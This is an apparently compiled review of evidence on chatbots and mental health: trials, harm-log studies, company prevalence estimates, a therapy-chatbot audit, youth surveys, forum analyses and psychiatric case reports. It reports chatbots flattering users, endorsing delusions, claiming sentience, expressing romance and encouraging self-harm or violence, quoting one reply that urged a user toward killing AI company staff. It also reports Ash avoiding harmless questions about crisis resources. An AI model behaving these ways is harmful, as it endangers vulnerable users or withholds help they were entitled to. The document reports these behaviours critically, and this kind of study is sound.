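Rare harms would be hard to detect even if trials excluded no one. Suppose 2,000 people use a chatbot for a month and none has a psychotic episode. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is then about 3 divided by the number of participants, or 0.15%. Among 100 million users, that rate would mean 150,000 episodes in a month. The trial would also need a comparison group, since some people become psychotic every month without using a chatbot.

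Researchers could study people at higher risk without exposing them to a chatbot expected to be harmful. Under a clinician's supervision, patients who already use a general-purpose assistant could receive either their usual version or one with stronger safeguards. This would test whether the safeguards help the people they are meant to protect. The trial would need a great many patients to detect an effect on suicide attempts, which are uncommon over a few weeks even in high-risk groups.

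## Conversation logs and usage data from deployed chatbots

Chat logs can include people and very long conversations that trials leave out, because nobody screened the users or limited their time. The most detailed collection comes from people who believe a chatbot harmed them. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analyzed 391,562 messages between 19 such people and their chatbots. Mehta and colleagues used nearly the same messages to study how delusions build up, and the DelusionEval benchmark replays conversations of this kind.

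### Nineteen people who reported harm

Some participants answered a recruitment survey. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organization for people emotionally harmed by AI, and some had already shared their logs with journalists. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. The typical conversation had 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067.

Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine involved discussions of AI sentience. After a chatbot explained physics incorrectly, one user came to believe they had invented a way to see the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another grew attached to a character while writing a screenplay and developed romantic feelings for the chatbot that played it. One participant died by suicide while messaging with a chatbot.

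After reading samples of the logs, the researchers wrote 28 codes, each defining something a message might do, such as claim that the chatbot is sentient or express suicidal thoughts. They then used an LLM, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to rate from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. The cutoff for a match was 7 or 9.

To check the judge, three people independently labeled each of 560 messages. The judge agreed moderately with the human majority (a kappa of .57), and the people agreed with one another only slightly more (.61). The judge marked 116 messages that the human majority rejected and missed only 8. The table shows how often people confirmed its labels for some of the chatbots' behaviors.

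| Chatbot behavior | Share of chatbot messages | Judge's labels that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms or encourages the user's views | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Claims abilities it lacks | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
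| Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The 21.2% figure for claims of sentience is therefore fairly reliable, but the 37.5% figure for grand significance may be much too high. The confirmation rates are also rough, because each check used a handful of messages.

Moore and colleagues report some form of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages, although a chart in the same paper shows more than 70%. Both figures depend on a broad definition of sycophancy that includes restating what someone has said, which is also a standard counseling technique. More obviously harmful behaviors were rarer. In 3.6% of messages, the chatbots claimed that other people admired the user, and in 2.7% they dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs.

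### Romantic talk and longer conversations

After a romantic message from the user or the chatbot, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as they did after other messages at the same relative point. They also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within three messages were 7.4 times the usual level, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times as high as usual.

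The analysis pools all participants' messages, so it cannot establish that romantic messages prolong conversations, though they may. A participant who treated the chatbot as a partner and had long conversations about everything would produce the same link between romance and conversation length. Moore and colleagues leave open whether topics such as romance cause heavy use or result from it. All 19 logs contained romantic messages from the user, and 15 contained at least five.

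### Replies to suicidal and violent thoughts

Two researchers read every user message that the judge had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 as suicidal and 82 of 133 as violent, and then looked at how the chatbots had responded.

When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots acknowledged their painful feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56.4%. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases. The chatbots responded worse to violent thoughts, discouraging them in 16.7% of cases and encouraging them in 33.3%. Elsewhere, the paper gives 17% for encouragement, which may be a mix-up with the figure for discouragement.

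In one exchange, a user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first. If he still wanted to burn them after that, it wrote, "do it with her beside you."

The example is alarming whatever the true percentage, but the percentages rest on weak evidence. The researchers checked the users' messages by hand but left the judge to label the replies. In the validation sample, people confirmed only 3 of the 10 messages that the judge had marked as facilitating violence, and 3 of 10 for self-harm. The real share of replies that encouraged violence could be well below a third. Most of the users' messages expressing suicidal or violent thoughts also came from very few people. Only three participants wrote five or more suicidal messages, and only two wrote five or more violent ones.

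### Why these logs cannot give a rate

Calculating how often chatbots harm people would require a count of everyone who used them. These logs come only from people who came forward, and the team excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The nineteen cases are consistent with harm to one user in a thousand or one in ten million.

The lack of a comparison group also limits what researchers can infer about causes from the logs. If equally heavy users who came to no harm had chatbots that were just as sycophantic, sycophancy might still contribute to delusional spirals, but it couldn't explain why these 19 people had one and the others didn't. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that many of the behaviors they coded also occur in ordinary conversations.

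### OpenAI's weekly estimates

Only chatbot companies can search all their users' conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of concern. The middle column of the table assumes 800 million weekly users, the same figure that the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* uses for its conversions.

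| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Adding the rows would count some people twice, since a user can show more than one sign. The total is between 1.2 million people, if the categories overlap completely, and about 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

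The weekly figure also gives little indication of the annual total. That total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, to about 62 million, or 7.8% of users, if they were different people each week. OpenAI hasn't said where in this range it falls.

Detection errors have a large effect on estimates when a problem is this rare. Suppose that 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that detects 90% of them, and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else, will flag 630 people correctly and 999 incorrectly. The company would report a rate of 0.16%, more than twice the true one. A system that misses most cases would instead produce a rate that is too low. OpenAI warns about this trade-off and says that its estimates may change materially, but it gives no error rates that would let outsiders correct them.

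The definitions also leave room for doubt, since "possible signs" are not a diagnosis. OpenAI's guidelines describe emotional reliance as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to emotional dependence. But a transcript usually can't show whether someone has stopped seeing friends, and the users counted as having "potentially heightened" attachment may include many who haven't.

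The percentages also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Any group of 800 million people will include many who are suicidal or psychotic, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot. To find out whether ChatGPT makes more people suicidal or psychotic, researchers would need to follow people over time or compare users with similar people who don't use it.

OpenAI also reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, but did not give the original rate. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, which would leave very different numbers of people with a bad reply. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes further safeguards but has no new prevalence estimates.

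### How much conversation is emotional

*How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, classified 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations as "affective," meaning that the user wanted coaching, counseling, companionship, romantic role-play or relationship advice. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Most affective conversations were about ordinary problems such as a career change or a difficult relationship.

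In the supportive conversations, users' language became slightly more positive by the end. This is mildly encouraging, but people often start by describing a problem and discuss it in more neutral terms later, so some of the change might happen with any listener. The study covered single conversations and didn't examine delusions, emotional dependence or extreme use.

Anthropic excluded conversations about creative writing because it regarded them as using Claude as a tool. In the harm logs, at least one delusion and one romantic attachment grew out of writing fiction, so a filter like this could discard such conversations before anyone looked for a problem.

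The share of conversations that are emotional also doesn't show how many people are having them. Suppose 1,000 users each have ten conversations a week. If 20 of them talk only about their feelings and the rest never do, 2% of conversations are emotional. The figure is also 2% if all 1,000 have one emotional conversation every five weeks. There may be 20 people in trouble in the first case and none in the second.

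Some evidence suggests that emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated in this way. For their 2025 research, OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran the trial with 981 participants. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their conversations also had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names and discussions of AI consciousness. As in the trial, distress could have caused heavy use rather than resulted from it.

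#### Anthropic's 2026 figures

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people sought personal guidance in about 6% of conversations. This figure is not directly comparable to the earlier 2.9%, because the new category covers anyone asking what they should do in their personal life, including about jobs and money, and leaves out people who want company without advice.

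An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was also sycophantic more often when users pushed back (18%) than when they didn't (9%). This fits the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues proposed.

These rates are far below the 80% in the harm logs, but the two studies counted different things. Anthropic's grader judged each conversation as a whole, checking for unearned praise and a failure to disagree or speak frankly. Moore and colleagues labeled individual messages and included simple restatements. The people in the harm logs probably received more flattery than the average Claude user, but these numbers can't show how much more.

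Anthropic also found that some people said they used AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. For them, the alternative to an imperfect chatbot may have been no advice. Another 22% mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals.

### Distorted beliefs in 1.5 million conversations

The harm logs are vivid but too unrepresentative to show how common harm is, and representative figures such as 2.9% don't measure it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring harm in a representative sample. The team, half of it from Anthropic, searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

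Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of the Claude conversations studied, or about one in 1,300. A conversation qualified if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as being in an acute crisis. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users.

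The researchers protected privacy by having a model summarize groups of similar conversations. In one group, Claude confirmed users' increasingly elaborate accounts of surveillance and persecution over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, with phrases such as "SMOKING GUN." In another, it agreed that users were prophets or divine beings. Nobody selected these conversations for harm, so they are good evidence that delusional spirals happen beyond the few people who have come forward.

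In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. Some people sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me." Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

The 0.076% is not a rate of delusions, since it also includes fabricated information. The validation was also fairly lenient. More than 95% of the judge's ratings were within one level of a human rating, but the scale had only four levels, so rating a moderate case as severe would count as agreement. Each conversation counted once regardless of length, so a spiral lasting 5,000 messages had the same weight as a request for a recipe.

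Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than to the average conversation, which supports the concern about training on short-term approval. These conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, but one possibility is that different people had started sending feedback.

### An audit of the therapy chatbot Ash

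All these figures come from general-purpose assistants, but *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations with the therapy chatbot Ash. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and a fifth received research funding from the company. The transcripts are private, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

Ash can respond to suicide or self-harm risk in two ways. The conversational model can refer the user to a crisis line, and a separate classifier scans the user's messages and can display a banner with crisis resources. To find conversations in which both had failed, the researchers ran an LLM judge on each conversation four times, and clinicians reviewed those the judge flagged but the classifier missed.

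The clinicians confirmed 80 cases of risk that the classifier had missed. In 77 of them, the conversational model had still given crisis resources. One user, for example, had invented a code of shapes and colors for suicidal thoughts and their urgency. The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, but the model interpreted them correctly.

The other three cases involved self-harm, and the users received no crisis resources in those conversations. One user later wrote that talking to Ash had made the urge go away. Whether the chatbot gave a helpline number is therefore not enough to determine whether the user was safe.

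Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. But clinicians found no risk in 264 of those conversations, so they couldn't fail the test. Excluding them raises the rate to at least 0.56% (3 of at most 536), which is still low.

The judge could also have missed cases, so clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without seeing its verdicts. Six contained suicide or self-harm risk, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The researchers calculate from this that failures occur in no more than about 0.5% of all conversations, but 99% of the sample contained no risk. For conversations that do contain risk, six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%.

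The audit covered only users who had agreed to share their data. It was limited to suicide and self-harm, so it provides no evidence about delusions or dependence.

#### Ash compared with general models

The researchers also sent Ash and six general-purpose models the same prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and substance use. An LLM judge marked 6.2% of Ash's replies as harmful, while the other models ranged from 17.2% (DeepSeek V3) to 52.0% (GPT-5.1). When the researchers added "This is for a presentation," Ash's rate doubled to 12.3%, and the other models ranged from 30.7% to 75.7%. DeepSeek V3 gave fewer harmful replies than Ash about substance use (4.1% against 9.9%).

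In another test, Ash almost never gave direct answers to the riskiest questions about suicide, but it also avoided harmless ones. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, it answered directly in 25 of 100 attempts, while the other models did so in 74 to 100. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash's low rate of direct answers could reflect indiscriminate avoidance rather than good judgment. Two further tests didn't distinguish between the models because all of them scored close to 100%.

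All the models ran without the instructions and safeguards of a finished product. The comparison suggests that training a model for mental health can reduce harmful replies to known prompts, but it can't show that the Ash app is safer than the ChatGPT app.

### When a companion changes or disappears

A company can alter or withdraw a chatbot overnight. In the harm logs, some users feared that "their" chatbot, which they believed was conscious, would be erased. They devised rituals and coded messages to carry its memory between conversations and to check that it was still the same chatbot. One user had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality despite new safeguards, then pasted the message into conversation after conversation. Moore and colleagues interpret these fears as fueling delusions about the developers, including one user's belief that OpenAI was committing genocide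 against AI.

Users without delusions can also feel a loss when a chatbot changes. In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic role-play from the app. Users complained that their companions had turned cold or no longer seemed like themselves, and some described grief. The next month Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

Users of general-purpose assistants can react the same way. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested that they had lost a friend or a source of support. The company restored access for paying subscribers within days, then retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

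Public complaints show that some people were distressed, but users who felt indifferent or relieved had little reason to post. The companies' logs could give a fuller picture, because these changes, like the withdrawal of the sycophantic update, could serve as rough substitutes for random assignment. Luka and OpenAI could check whether messages about suicidal thoughts or loneliness became more common afterward, how long any increase lasted, and whether the most attached users fared worst.

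Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots stop expressing romantic or platonic attachment and claiming to be sentient. This might keep a new user from forming an unhealthy bond, but someone who has spent a year talking to an affectionate chatbot could experience the change as a sudden rejection, much as Replika's users did.

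## Surveys, interviews and forum posts

Chat logs leave out everyone who doesn't use a chatbot, and they reveal little about a user's friends, family or reasons for starting a conversation. Researchers can ask people about all of this, but the answers depend on memory, candor and the exact question asked. In reports from 2026, estimates of the share of young people who turn to chatbots for emotional support range from about 3% to more than half.

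### Why the totals differ so much

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, asking each of them about their use of AI in several ways (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The results show how much the wording matters, since 68% had asked AI for advice but 33% had used it as a companion.

In a survey question, "advice" covers far more than emotional problems, including which laptop to buy. "Companionship" describes a relationship, and many people who turn to a chatbot for comfort wouldn't call it a companion. "Mental health support" leaves out people who don't label their problem that way. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 15-year-old in Texas who was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He wanted reassurance, but he might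 well say no if asked whether he used a chatbot for mental health support.

"Companion" can also mean a type of product. Common Sense Media, an online safety group, surveyed over 1,000 teenagers in spring 2025. The Express Tribune's *One-third of teens reportedly use AI for friendship or romantic chat* (2025) reported that more than 70% had used AI companions such as Character.AI or Replika, but only a third used them for friendship or romantic conversation.

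*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), a nationally representative study by the research organization RAND, found that about a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the figure at 19.2%, up from 13.1% in RAND's survey a year earlier, and describes the use as getting help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. In *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care*, The Jed Foundation, a suicide prevention nonprofit, reports that it and Surgo Health surveyed more than 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24, and only 12% said they used AI tools for mental health support.

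Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots* reported that the earlier RAND survey had 1,058 respondents. That gives a margin of error of about two percentage points. If the second sample was similar in size, a six-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. HealthDay reports that 63% of the young people who sought such advice had told no one, so a survey of parents or doctors would miss most of them.

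Survey results also depend on who answers and how broad the question is. The highest total comes from The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026). Its 5,500 students attended 21 schools and districts that had enrolled with the foundation, and such schools may differ from others. The question was also very broad. A 17-year-old told NPR that she asks a chatbot to help her prioritize tasks when she has too many, and she would count as someone who uses AI when overwhelmed. At the low end, Sandle (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* that nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had used chatbots for mental health support, with markedly higher use among marginalized and vulnerable young people.

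Other surveys also used different wordings. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* covers Ontario students from grade 4 up, and Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* describes a poll in four countries. Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) covers a University of Bath study. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University in the United States gives figures for adults, and YouGov's *Latest study on chatbot use in Australia* gives a figure for Australians in general.

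| Source | People surveyed | Date | Use counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandle | Adolescents in England | Reported November 2026 | Mental health support | Nearly 3% |
| YouGov | Australians | May 2026 | Sharing personal thoughts or feelings | 15% |
| HealthDay | Americans aged 12–21 | Reported June 2026 | Help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| University of Ottawa | 39,761 Ontario students, grades 4–12 | May 2025 to March 2026 | Help with feelings or relationship advice | 21% |
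| Times Higher Education | Students | Reported November 2026 | Mental health help | One in four |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adults who use the internet | 2026 | Social interactions with LLMs | 27% |
| Gault | People aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Reported November 2026 | Companionship | 33% |
| Reuters | 3,800 people aged 11–25 in France, Germany, Ireland and Sweden | Early 2026 | Discussing intimate or personal matters | Nearly half |
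| The Jed Foundation | More than 5,500 US middle and high school students | October 2025 to April 2026 | Using AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | More than half |

These figures count people, not conversations, so they don't contradict Anthropic's 2.9%.

### Loneliness and distress

People who use chatbots for emotional support tend to be lonelier and have poorer mental health than people who don't. In the Gallup survey, those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The Ontario students who sought emotional help or relationship advice from a chatbot were more likely to have serious emotional problems, to feel isolated and to doubt that they mattered to others. NPR reports that the American students who used AI in emotional distress had poorer mental health and more often had a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts.

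A single survey can't show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely, and that 80 of the lonely ones and 160 of the others use a chatbot for support. A third of the users are then lonely, compared with 16% of the non-users. The same counts could arise if lonely teenagers sought out chatbots, if chatbots made some teenagers lonely, or if something else, such as a move to a new school, led to both.

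Questions about lifetime history can mislead in the same way. They don't separate suicide attempts that happened before a student first used a chatbot, which chatbot use can't have caused, from later attempts. Kayla Anderson, who led The Jed Foundation's research, told NPR that the direction of the relationship is unclear from the data.

Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 496 Americans. In it, 10% said that chatbots had made them less lonely, 5% said more lonely, 45% had noticed no change, and 40% had never used one. Among users alone, about 17% said less lonely and 8% said more. This is mildly encouraging, but people can't know how lonely they would have been without the chatbot. Someone who has gradually stopped calling friends may say that a chatbot eased their loneliness, even if it also helped cause it.

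YouGov reports that loneliness in Australia fell from 39% to 29% between September 2025 and May 2026, while Australians were using chatbots in more personal ways. Many other things could have changed over those eight months, so this national trend doesn't show whether chatbot use affected loneliness either.

#### Following the same people over time

In a longitudinal survey, researchers question the same people more than once, so they can at least see which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Their results depended on how they measured loneliness. Increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt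 less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt.

These results could reflect a loop in which lonely people turn to chatbots and then feel lonelier. If so, both links should also appear on the broader measure, but only one did. That measure may have missed a small effect because its scores were stable, which left less change to predict. According to PsyPost, Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

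The order of events doesn't prove cause, either, since losing a job could lead someone to chat more at first and feel lonelier later. The month-long randomized trials found little average effect on loneliness, but slower changes that those trials would miss could appear over 12 months. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest the link in young people might run both ways.

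### Types of user

Averages can hide large differences between groups of users. A Stanford study of 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use it mainly for companionship, and that this use was associated with lower well-being. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) presents this as a risk for users with few other people to turn to. The headline's "worsen" implies causation, which this association does not establish.

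Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, looked for types of user among 467 British and American adults who used AI socially. Three-quarters of them named a general-purpose assistant as their companion. The researchers used latent profile analysis, which assumes that a sample is a mixture of groups, each with its own typical scores, and estimates the groups that best fit everyone's answers. Their five measures included how practical people's reasons for using AI were, how enriching they found the exchanges and whether they thought the AI could feel.

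Five profiles emerged, ranging from "objectified-utilitarian" to "intimate-bonded." They form a fairly orderly scale, so they may be parts of one continuum rather than separate kinds of people. Practical use and companionship tended to go together. Some users felt deep companionship without attributing a mind to the AI.

The more bonded groups felt much more cared for and connected, but the profiles were only weakly related to loneliness. The first result is partly expected, because Sahandi and Banks built the profiles in part from questions about closeness. The second is more informative because they didn't use loneliness to build the profiles. It suggests that a person can feel close to a chatbot and still be about as lonely as other users.

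Sahandi and Banks also summarize an earlier typology by Liu and colleagues, who sorted users of companion chatbots into seven types. The names include "Fulfilled Dependent," "Lonely Light" and "Well-Adjusted Moderate," which suggests that dependent users can be content and light users can be lonely. But Liu and colleagues used loneliness and problematic use to create the types, so the types show how the two combine but aren't separate evidence that one leads to the other.

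### What users say they gain

Across several kinds of study, people give similar reasons for confiding in a chatbot. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analyzed Reddit discussions and found that users valued constant availability, anonymity, freedom from judgment and not having to burden anyone. Some used a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation with a person.

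*Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (Lin and Hou, 2026) reports similar accounts from seven undergraduates, all in romantic relationships. One said of her partner, "I would tell ChatGPT things I would never tell him." Students who were comfortable with closeness described the chatbot as an addition to the people they relied on. Students who disliked feeling vulnerable were more likely to use it instead of opening up to a partner, and one called it a possible "crutch." The study illustrates this difference but can't establish it, because it had only seven participants, who chose their own attachment style from a short description.

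In the survey by The Jed Foundation and Surgo Health, 65% of users said they had turned to generative AI because they had no one they trusted to talk to. Young people whose caregivers hadn't supported them when they asked for help, or who didn't know that professional help was possible, were two to three times more likely to have used it.

In the European poll, 51% of respondents found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 49% for healthcare professionals and 37% for psychologists. More found it easy to talk to friends (68%) and parents (61%). In Elon University's May 2026 survey of 1,000 adults who use AI socially, 59% said they would rather talk with friends or family, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center.

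Reports of benefit outnumber reports of harm. In a survey of adolescents by Myers and co-authors, 65% believed that AI had helped them or a friend, and 9% reported harmful experiences. The two figures are not quite comparable because the first includes friends' good experiences. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* found that short-term relief was common but did not consistently lead to good experiences over time. Neutral or negative experiences were more common when AI replaced care than when it was part of wider support.

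In the survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, many respondents likewise reported comfort, confidence and good advice, but more than a third thought their chatbot agreed with them too much. The share whose chatbot is too agreeable could be higher. People in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies as better, so many users may not recognize flattery as a fault.

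### Attachment and dependence on Reddit

Forum posts contain more of the bad experiences and describe them in far more detail than a questionnaire allows. Laestadius and colleagues analyzed 736 posts from Reddit's Replika community in "Too human and not human enough." According to the summary of that study in *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Moylan and Doherty, 2025), many users formed close attachments, which they found easier because Replika seemed sentient and appeared to return their affection. Some worried that their own poor mental health was affecting the chatbot, for instance when it wrote about not wanting to be alive. At times its behavior resembled that of an abusive partner.

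Moylan and Doherty also describe a study by Pentina and colleagues, based on interviews and surveys with 76 Replika users. People who used the app to meet social needs were more likely to become attached. Some users trusted the app more because they knew it was AI.

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, examined 22,374 discussions posted on the Character.AI forum between October 2022 and March 2025. Members used the chatbots for company and to act out stories with favorite fictional characters. Many both played a part and directed the chatbot's performance. They described emotional attachment and embarrassment. Ma and colleagues argue that this embarrassment makes anonymous posts valuable, because people may hide intimate or violent role-play from an interviewer.

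Dependence is the main subject in Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*. They collected 2,428 posts from two forums, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction, and had language models help to assign each post a main theme. Trouble with self-control was the largest category:

| Theme within the category | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction, dependence and displaced relationships | 176 | 14.9% |
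| Relapse, recovery and support | 153 | 12.9% |
| Coping and self-help | 72 | 6.1% |
| Mental health harms and harmful replies | 56 | 4.7% |

One person described a year of dependence on a chatbot while isolated, which ended in guilt and shame after the chatbot produced a disturbing reply. The person hoped this would be a turning point. Another had long depended on an AI system and became distressed after the platform changed. An emotion classifier detected more disgust, fear and anger than sadness in that post, so for some users, losing a familiar chatbot may feel more like betrayal than grief.

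The many posts about losing control are weak evidence about chatbot users in general, because r/ChatbotAddiction exists for people who think they use chatbots too much. Judging by the counts, the percentages cover about 1,185 posts, fewer than half of those collected.

Forum studies include only people who choose to post. People whose chatbot helped them through one bad week have little reason to write about it, and those who are most unwell may not be able to. Ma and colleagues started from the top-ranking posts on the Character.AI forum, so other members' votes also influenced what they read. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people who post on Reddit may not represent other AI users. Forum studies are useful for finding experiences to ask about in a questionnaire, but they can't measure how common those experiences are.

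People can also misdescribe their own use, wherever they report it. Lin and Hou cite the Stanford study of Character.AI users, in which only 11.8% said they used the chatbot for companionship but 92.9% showed companionship-like behavior in their chat logs. Some of the gap may come from how people define companionship, since a person can exchange affectionate messages with a character and sincerely regard it as entertainment. Still, researchers who ask only about "companionship" could miss most of the people who behave as though they have a companion.

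### Professionals' opinions of Wysa and Replika

Users can say whether a reply felt helpful, but they may not notice what a trained listener would have asked. In mid-2023, Moylan and Doherty recruited eight people who worked in mental health or social care to try both Wysa and Replika: two trainee psychotherapists, two assistant psychologists, two crisis line volunteers, a social worker and a social care worker. Each played a client from their own line of work, such as someone facing homelessness or domestic violence, usually for 10 to 15 minutes with each app.

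The professionals strongly criticized both chatbots. They thought some replies were likely to cause harm, found the care generic and worried that users would become dependent or open to manipulation. Manipulation concerned them because trust is central to therapy, where clients reveal things that another person could use against them. Their own trust in each chatbot was low to medium on a standard questionnaire.

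Trust in Wysa and Replika did not differ significantly (p = .48), even though Wysa is a therapy chatbot and Replika a companion. With so few raters, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The participants also had less than two years' experience on average, and two of them had done crisis line work, as had the lead researcher. Most importantly, they tested the 2023 versions, so their judgments of particular replies can't be applied to current models, though their worries about dependence may still apply.

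## Psychiatric case reports and patient records

Published case reports are the most detailed evidence on how chatbot use and serious mental illness interact, but there are still few of them. Psychiatrists can examine the patient, talk to relatives and sometimes read the chat log, so they can often find out whether the patient was already ill, had stopped sleeping or had taken drugs before the trouble with the chatbot began. Surveys and forum posts rarely include this information. Hospital records cover far more patients, but in much less detail.

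### From hypothesis to case reports

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality. It can include delusions, which Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* describes as false beliefs that someone holds very strongly despite contrary evidence. It can also include hallucinations, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking. These are unrelated to an LLM's "hallucinations", a distinction that *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* calls crucial. Psychosis can occur in different conditions, such as schizophrenia and severe mania, a period of abnormally high energy and mood.

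In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in an editorial that chatbots could cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. As PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis* explains, he reasoned that the conversation feels human even though the user knows it isn't, and that this conflict might set off psychosis in someone predisposed to it. Chatbot users, and especially their relatives, then began writing to him about such problems. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he later called on clinicians to publish case reports with their patients' consent.

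The first reports varied widely. One of the earliest, which Abesadze and colleagues summarize, concerns a 60-year-old man who developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. He had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, following misinformation from a chatbot. A headline writer could easily have called this "AI psychosis" too, although no chatbot had encouraged a delusion.

### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

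Some psychiatrists object to the word "psychosis." In a Wired article quoted in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, James MacCabe of King's College London called it a misnomer and preferred "AI delusional disorder." Many of the reported patients had delusions but no hallucinations, so the broader word may suggest more symptoms than they had.

Other proposed names avoid implying that AI was the cause. Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, prefers "AI-associated psychosis," according to UCSF (2026). *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI-associated delusions." *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) keeps the popular term, but only as a description, not as a proposed diagnosis.

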